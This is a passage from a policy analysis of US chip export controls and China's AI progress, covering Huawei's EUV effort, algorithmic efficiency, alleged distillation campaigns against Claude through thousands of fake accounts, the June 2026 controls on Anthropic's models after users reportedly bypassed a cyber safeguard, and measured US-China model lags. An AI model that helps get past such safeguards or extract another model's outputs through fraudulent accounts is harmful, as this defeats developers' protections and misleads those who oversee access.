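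The official target is to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. According to an earlier report cited by CSIS, Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometer production in 2026 and volume manufacturing in 2027, so that schedule has already slipped. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

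Even a machine that prints a working chip in 2030 would not supply many data centers that year. Its makers would have to build copies, ideally without scavenged ASML parts, and keep them running around the clock. SMIC would then have to tune its production process to them. On the other hand, the prototype already existed when ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology.

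Huawei has a second plan in case EUV takes too long. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of circuitry and shortens the connections between them, and the company claims that by 2031 it will reach transistor densities comparable to a 1.4-nanometer process. Jacobs points out in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* that Huawei has not released independent performance data and that stacked circuits trap heat. Huawei now uses the technique in a phone processor, which is much smaller and cooler than an AI chip. Stacking also does little to relieve a shortage of manufacturing capacity, because SMIC still has to print every layer.

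### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls extend the argument about Huawei's protected home market to China's whole chip industry. They argue that large orders pay for research and give Huawei and SMIC experience that helps them improve. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a "virtuous cycle" and notes that SMIC's profit rose 123 percent in the third quarter of 2026. ASML's chief executive has also warned that further bans will speed up his Chinese rivals, although he has a commercial interest in opposing them.

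Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington policy institute, notes that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015. The American controls began to take shape only after 2019. According to The Cipher Brief, the Semiconductor Industry Association puts Chinese state support at well over $150 billion from 2014 to 2030.

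The Chinese government wanted independence in chips before the American controls began, but the controls may still have affected the pace. They probably sped up the move away from Nvidia's CUDA software, because a state fund can build factories but can't easily make Alibaba's engineers switch.

Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. It has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components, and its European technology chief says it has no plans to sell AI chips in Europe because it has to supply China first. Extra orders therefore do little to raise its output in the short run, while export controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit it. The analyst James Sanders considers stronger controls on chipmaking equipment the most important way to hold back China's AI chip industry.

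The two sides are partly discussing different controls. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. Washington could in principle drop the chip restrictions and keep the tool restrictions. But Beijing has also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips, so Huawei would probably keep most of its protected market even if Washington allowed unrestricted chip sales.

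China could buy most of the tools for making older kinds of chips, and its companies grew quickly in that market without an American ban driving customers to them. AI Frontiers notes that this expansion has lowered profits so much that Western companies invest less. In AI chips, where the tools are restricted, China was still a marginal producer in 2025. This contrast favors the supporters' view, though advanced chips are also much harder to make.

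Evidence over the next few years could show whether the controls are speeding up China's toolmakers. If they are, Chinese machines should replace foreign ones fastest in the categories that Washington restricts, and more slowly where plants can still buy from abroad. Spending on chip equipment in China rose more than 53 percent in early 2025, but that figure doesn't separate the two groups. Yields at SMIC and CXMT would be even more informative. If yields improve rapidly under the pressure of large orders, the critics' argument gets stronger. If output levels off when the Taiwanese dies and foreign memory run out, the tool controls are working.

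### When China could supply itself

Forecasts of Chinese independence range over more than ten years, partly because they refer to different things.

| Forecast or target | Date |
|---|---|
| Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei: more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain | 2028 |
| Beijing's target for working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| The same, according to people close to the project | 2030 |
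| Huawei: density comparable to 1.4 nanometers without EUV | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project: significant amounts of homegrown chips, weak enforcement | early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project: independence, strong enforcement | late 2030s |

Ren's target is less ambitious than it sounds, because a country could make 70 percent of its chip supplies by value or number and still import the parts that AI chips need most. The analyst Martijn Rasser thinks the 2028 deadline is possible for older components and packaging but "not credible for leading-edge semiconductors."

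The AI Futures Project thinks China cannot build a fully domestic chip supply chain until 2030 at the earliest. It thinks the United States and its allies could delay this until between 2035 and 2040 if they extended their controls to the equipment and components that Chinese plants still buy, and enforced those controls strictly.

Evidence since then makes the early 2030s look plausible. If an EUV machine produced working chips around 2030, plants could be using such machines a few years later, and CXMT has time to improve its memory. The late 2030s now seem somewhat less likely, because China already has an EUV prototype and hundreds of DUV machines that it can use in the meantime. To delay China that long, the allies would have to withhold parts, servicing and new machines for a decade.

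Even if China made every part of its own AI chips in 2032, it might still produce far fewer than TSMC, at several times the cost per chip. Sanders expects China to develop a fully domestic industry eventually, whatever the United States does. If so, the controls would mainly determine how long that takes and how much compute China goes without in the meantime.

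## Algorithmic efficiency, distillation and copied models

A chip shortage holds China back less if its laboratories can do more with the chips they have. A better model design, training procedure or choice of data lets a developer get the same result with less compute. Chinese laboratories can invent such improvements, learn them from American competitors, or skip some of the work by copying what American models can do.

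### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues, who studied language models going back to 2012, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimated a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for only catching up to a level that some model had already reached.

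The estimates vary so much partly because the gain depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, their results on a mathematics test implied a compute saving of several orders of magnitude. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the saving was only severalfold, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Matching a known level of capability takes fewer resources than reaching it first. The first laboratory to get there has to try many approaches, most of which fail, while a follower knows that the goal is attainable and often has a rough idea of the method. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A follower can also tune a small model for the tests people will use to judge it, or train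 it on the leader's outputs. These shortcuts do little to help anyone surpass the leader, so the MIRI estimate is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and adds no chips would reach the leader's present level once algorithms became ten times more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months.

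| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Time to make up for a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | Never |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate | 15 months |
| 16-fold | Bottom of the MIRI range | 10 months |
| 50- to 60-fold | Top of both ranges | 7 months |

But the leader can use the better algorithms too. If it does, it also gets ten times as much out of its chips over those 15 months. The follower then reaches the leader's earlier level of effective compute, but the leader still has ten times as much as the follower.

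That is reassuring for someone who wants an edge over China, but less so for someone who wants to confine a takeoff. Confinement depends on when a Chinese project can first build an AI system able to do AI research, and better algorithms bring that date closer even if the gap in effective compute stays the same.

To close the gap, the follower needs improvements that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI considers whether laboratories with a tenth of the leader's compute could get such improvements by inventing better algorithms, copying the leader's ideas or training on its models' outputs. It thinks only training on outputs clearly favors the follower, and that all three methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

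### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a Chinese laboratory training a strong model with less computing power. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, or about eight weeks. Meta had reported about 31 million chip-hours on H100s for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model released five months earlier that was generally no better.

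Much of the saving came from V3's design. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also sped up much of the arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers, and found a way to compress what the model stores about earlier text. Some of this was already known. Years before, Google had published models that use only some of their weights at a time, and Meta had chosen a simpler design because it made training more stable.

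DeepSeek's famous $6 million figure ($5.6 million before rounding) is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. At the price of an H200 in China, 2,048 chips would cost about $55 million. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models.

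DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, having made it from V3 with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in all, a tenth of its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which it calls a speculative guess.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are not good evidence of what a laboratory can do when chip controls work, because they were trained on H800s, which the first controls allowed and which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic. The models do show that about 2,000 good chips were enough for one competitive training run at the end of 2024, though the research behind such a run takes many more.

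DeepSeek V4 is harder to interpret, because a model that can run on Huawei's chips may have been trained on others. Anthropic cites reports from the US government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. If those reports are right, V4's quality is partly a result of weak enforcement, and better algorithms and Huawei don't account for all of it.

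### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more inventive

Critics of the controls often say that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese engineers to become more inventive, and DeepSeek's V3 contains a clear example. The H800 has slower links between chips than the H100, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code that sends data between chips while the chips are still calculating. They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s.

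Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models and making inference more efficient. They also counted how often developers copied the code of open language-model projects to modify it. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

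Jin and colleagues present these results as associations, and the release of ChatGPT could explain some of them. OpenAI released it less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and researchers everywhere began working on how to run large language models cheaply. Measuring China's shift relative to other countries helps separate it from that worldwide trend, but Chinese companies also started further behind and had their own commercial reasons to favor cheap, open models.

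More research on efficiency also does not necessarily mean more invention overall. Epoch AI accepts that a laboratory with small training runs can gamble on unusual designs because it loses less when one fails. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and many of the most important advances of recent years, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Those companies also had the most money and could hire the best researchers, so chips may not be the whole explanation. Chinese executives do not talk about scarcity as an advantage. One at a large cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, described the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China as "huge, really huge."

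The shortage of compute has probably changed the direction of Chinese research more than its pace. Even if it has sped research up, a laboratory with a tenth of its competitors' compute would need algorithms ten times as efficient as theirs to make up the difference, and would have to keep them secret. DeepSeek has published many of its best ideas, and American companies can use them on far more chips.

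### What American companies and officials allege about distillation

Distillation originally meant training one model to match the probabilities that a stronger one assigns to each possible output. Today, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, it usually means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to produce similar ones. Developers everywhere use the technique to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

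OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had done this after R1 came out. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had accessed OpenAI's models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The table combines these earlier figures, collected in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, with the much higher ones Anthropic gave in September, reported in Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026).

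| Company | Claude exchanges, disclosed February or June 2026 | Claude exchanges, disclosed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |

Alibaba's traffic allegedly peaked at almost 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fake accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Traffic like that should be fairly easy to notice, but other methods are harder to spot. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. One of those questions, from an engineer at a Chinese state company, contained the internal code and secrets of several organizations, so Beijing may have its own reasons to object. SenseTime,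 another Chinese developer, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such purchases are hard to stop because the original users had legitimate accounts.

The American agencies go further than the companies. They accuse six Chinese developers of taking billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six developers' strategy and recommend that American developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

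The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for later updates, though not for the original V3 and R1. SCSP cautions that Anthropic's counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified.

China's government calls the charges "unfounded accusations" and says that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. It has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the charges as a reason to hold back Chinese AI. The claim that distillation is common has some force, since the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas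 Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and the government's reply doesn't address the fake accounts.

### How much a model can learn from another

Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability with a fairly small amount of data. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

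The student model also has to be large enough to come close to its teacher's performance. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion weights distilled from it scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use, because their developers chose the training data with those tests in mind.

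Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If severalfold means three to five times, distillation saves a Chinese laboratory five to seven months, based on the growth rates used earlier to convert compute into months. By the central estimates, it would have shortened the American lead more than smuggling did.

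Others think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog essay, argues that answers from a leading model help a new one learn to reason but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to leading models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Laboratories could also distill from open-weight models instead. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best of these are now strong enough for the purpose, though they are weaker than Claude or GPT.

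The volume of requests doesn't show how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Alibaba would hardly have sent 151 million requests if the answers were useless, but distillation is so much cheaper than training that even a modest benefit would justify it. Test scores don't show this either, because they reflect both what a laboratory copied and what it worked out itself. The best evidence would come from American companies blocking most of this traffic for a year. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models should then fall noticeably further behind.

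Distillation would probably help China less during a takeoff. It requires access to the model being copied, and an American company whose best system was speeding up its own research might decide not to sell that access. The company would lose revenue and perhaps some political support, but its competitors would be unable to copy the system. Reasoning models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning of their own, which takes chips. Anthropic similarly says that Chinese laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

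### Papers, open weights, staff and theft

Ideas also spread through published research. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a laboratory that understood a new method on the day it came out might still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying were enough.

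Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the training. At present this helps other countries more than China, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. Running the models still takes hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each, a single copy would fill the memory of about 20 H200s.

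Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. They move both ways between the United States and China, but junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A government could change this quickly by restricting travel or frightening foreign researchers into leaving, and American policy toward Chinese scientists may matter as much as laboratory security in determining where this knowledge goes.

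Weight theft is the most dangerous channel for the chip strategy. Distillation gives a follower an imperfect copy of a model that is on sale, while a thief gets the whole model, possibly one its developer never released. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take a little over six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. The thief needs no training compute, so a chip shortage limits only how many copies can run. With a tenth of the leader's chips, China could run about a tenth as many AI researchers, but they would be as good as the leader's. The campaigns that Anthropic and the American agencies described collected model outputs, a much less serious loss than weights.

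### From controlling chips to controlling models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities, and on June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

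The government believed that users could bypass the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

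The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. On June 30 he also lifted the restriction on Fable, after the company agreed to look for and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

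The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a 2018 power over emerging technologies that the department had never used, and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. Neither had ever supported a license requirement for every foreigner. Mayer Brown also points out that BIS had advised three times that using software over the internet is not an export, the same difficulty it later faced over rented chips. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

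The June letters were an admission that controlling chips isn't enough. A person in Beijing with a disguised account can use an American model without owning any advanced chips, and can save its answers to train another model. Yet controlling the models was much cruder than controlling chips. Nvidia can ask who is buying a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Anthropic has to identify an enormous number of users. Some of them reach it through resellers that hide their location, so a license requirement would stop honest foreigners before it stopped those users.

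It also divided the bloc. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) emphasizes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They now have a reason to build or adopt alternatives. The chip strategy depends on allies withholding their technology from China at some cost to themselves. They may be less willing to do so if Washington might keep the resulting AI for Americans.

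Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only about three days in June and two weeks in July by then, so if the allegation is true, a few weeks of access were enough to be useful. British and American government testers found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights by July 27.

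## The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Kimi K3 reopened the argument over how far Chinese AI trails American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI." The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Others thought K3 was about six months behind, though most of this disagreement is about what to measure.

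### How evaluators turn test scores into months

Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score on its Capabilities Index and measuring how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

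Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 study. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier gains about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. The choice of method can therefore nearly double the estimated lag.

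The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, runs the models itself. Its statistical model assigns an ability to each AI system and a difficulty to each task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

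CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for the next leading Chinese model. GLM-5.2's overall performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity performance was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests open models only on cybersecurity. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It thinks its results slightly underestimate open models because it did not optimize its setup for them.

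*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated that Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier by 1.5 months on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and by about 5 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months, with index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

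| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | May 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields tested | July 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Best open and closed models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
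| scaling01 | Kimi K3, two general indexes | July 2026 | 1.5 or 5 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### What distorts the figures

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found that V4 looked about as good as American models only two months older. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 further behind, at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The gap also clearly varies by test in CAISI's July results. The first three tests in the table are public, and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, is private.

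| Test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |

Developers can train for a public test but not for one they have never seen. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the first two tests have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones.

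CAISI is not a neutral party. According to NIST, which houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek showed that "American AI dominates." But CAISI chose its tests for V4 before it saw the results, and its figures are close to those of Epoch AI and the British institute.

The two estimates of Kimi K3's lag are also based on different tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty, and K3 did poorly on research-level mathematics.

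Gaps stated as percentages are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces the Stanford figure to a site that rates models by having people choose the better of two answers. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing how the models compare. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time,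 which is weak evidence of which model could do AI research.

The open-closed comparison roughly matches the Chinese-American one because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. However, Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, which had one of the highest Chinese scores of 2025, and OpenAI has published the weights of a few weaker models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the open-closed gap would grow even if Chinese models were as good as before.

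These comparisons all leave out models that laboratories have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and three and a half months before it released Fable 5 to the public. A takeoff would begin with the models that laboratories use internally, so the lag that matters for keeping it inside one bloc could be months longer than the published one. Chinese laboratories also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

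The published lags are also backward-looking. They give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched, whereas confinement depends on how long China will take to match today's best American model. Chinese models were about 6 months behind in July 2026 by the backward measure, according to scaling01's trend lines. They would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027 on the same trend lines, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. The forward lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump and Chinese scores have been rising more slowly on this index.

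Finally, a lag in months doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, which depends on the number of chips and how much computing each copy needs. Chinese models may need less. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. If prices were proportional to the computing used, an eightfold American advantage in chips would become a little over a fourfold advantage in copies. But prices also include profit, and American companies may charge a higher markup.

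### The lag with and without the controls

Epoch AI's series begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it has no data from before them. But it covers the months when the controls were weakest, before the October 2023 rule cut off the H800. The lag was nevertheless longest in the spring of 2024 and shrank after China had been limited to the H20.

The shorter lag does not show that the controls failed. Chinese laboratories started late on large language models and could make easy gains at first, and the H800s they had bought kept working for years. The lag may also have shrunk less than it seems. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 is six months behind, less than earlier Chinese models were, but adds that "the months are denser now." Epoch AI's growth rates support him. Models that do not reason at length before answering made up the whole frontier in early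 2024 and have improved by about 6 points a year, while the frontier since then has improved by about 14. At those rates, a 14-month lag in 2024 and a 6-month lag in 2026 both equal about 7 points.

The lag also fluctuates as companies release new models. The best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index stayed near 145 from July to December 2025, while American models reached 150 in August and 154 in November. Kimi K3 then scored an estimated 155.5. China appeared to be falling behind in December 2025 and catching up in July 2026, though chip supply didn't change enough to explain either. A change of two or three months in the lag between readings is therefore weak evidence about any policy.

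How long the lag would have been without the controls can only be estimated. The AI Futures Project attributes a 60 percent rise in the cost of compute to the controls. Without that rise, Chinese companies could have bought more compute with the same money, and the American advantage at the end of 2025 would have been about 5 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. By the earlier formula for converting compute into time, the lag would then have been two months shorter. If Chinese companies had also spent more and brought the ratio down to 3 to 1, it would have been about four months shorter. By these estimates, the controls account for perhaps a third of the lag, or half at most.

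Even without the controls, Chinese companies might not have been able to spend much more. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that both the controls and a lack of capital hold them back. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The formula also leaves out wider effects of the controls, such as the turn toward open models that Jin and colleagues associate with them. Without the controls, fewer Chinese models might be available to download and test.

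### Why the lag is shorter than the chip gap suggests

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that China is about six and a half months behind even though the United States has 16 times its computing power. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close roughly half of that gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories closely. These figures may all come from the same IFP analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

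The puzzle is smaller if the right ratio is 8 to 1, the best estimate for the end of 2025. That ratio implies a lag of about nine months, which is only one to three months longer than the measured lag of six to eight months. The ratio might be closer to 16 to 1 by the end of 2026, but developers trained most of the models tested so far before then.

Chan attributes China's small lag partly to chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centers, and distillation of American models. If he is right, the lag should grow toward a year during 2027, provided that the new rule on rented chips works and American companies stop most of the distillation. If enforcement is weak, the lag should stay near six months.

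Leakage should also be visible in what Chinese models can and cannot do. On a test of writing software exploits, the leading American models averaged 76 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, which include few on hacking because Anthropic's filters block them. That may be right about K3, but GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in cybersecurity than overall, by CAISI's measure.

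Alternatively, the controls may take time to work. Chinese laboratories still have chips they bought under looser rules, while the largest American clusters are only now producing models. In that case the lag should grow in 2027 even if smuggling and copying continue. The first signs would be late releases and rationed access, and Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed models because it lacks chips. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may also be widening because American companies use AI to speed up development. Chinese companies can do some of this too; scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run faster.

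The third explanation is that compute matters less for capability than supporters of the controls believe. The lag would then stay at about four to eight months in 2027, or shrink, even if the compute ratio doubled and the leaks stopped. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's index.

Another year of data may not settle the matter. If the compute ratio doubles from 8 to 16, the formula adds only about three months to the lag, and evaluators' estimates of the lag can differ by more than that for a single model. A longer lag despite continued smuggling and copying would support the second explanation. It would also help to know when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on private tests. A steady six-month lag would have put that date in October 2026, and scaling01's trend puts it in March 2027.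 If no Chinese model has matched it by the end of 2027, the third explanation will be hard to defend.

### What Chinese executives say about compute

The few public statements from Chinese executives suggest that chips matter a great deal. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that money was never his company's problem, and the cloud executive quoted by Anthropic thought American chips made a huge difference. Zhipu's reported delays also suggest this.

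A Chinese company that trails its competitors has good reasons to blame a shortage of chips. The explanation reassures investors, and it may persuade Beijing to approve imports or subsidize domestic chips. American supporters of the controls are also more likely to quote an executive who blames the shortage than one who says the company is managing well.

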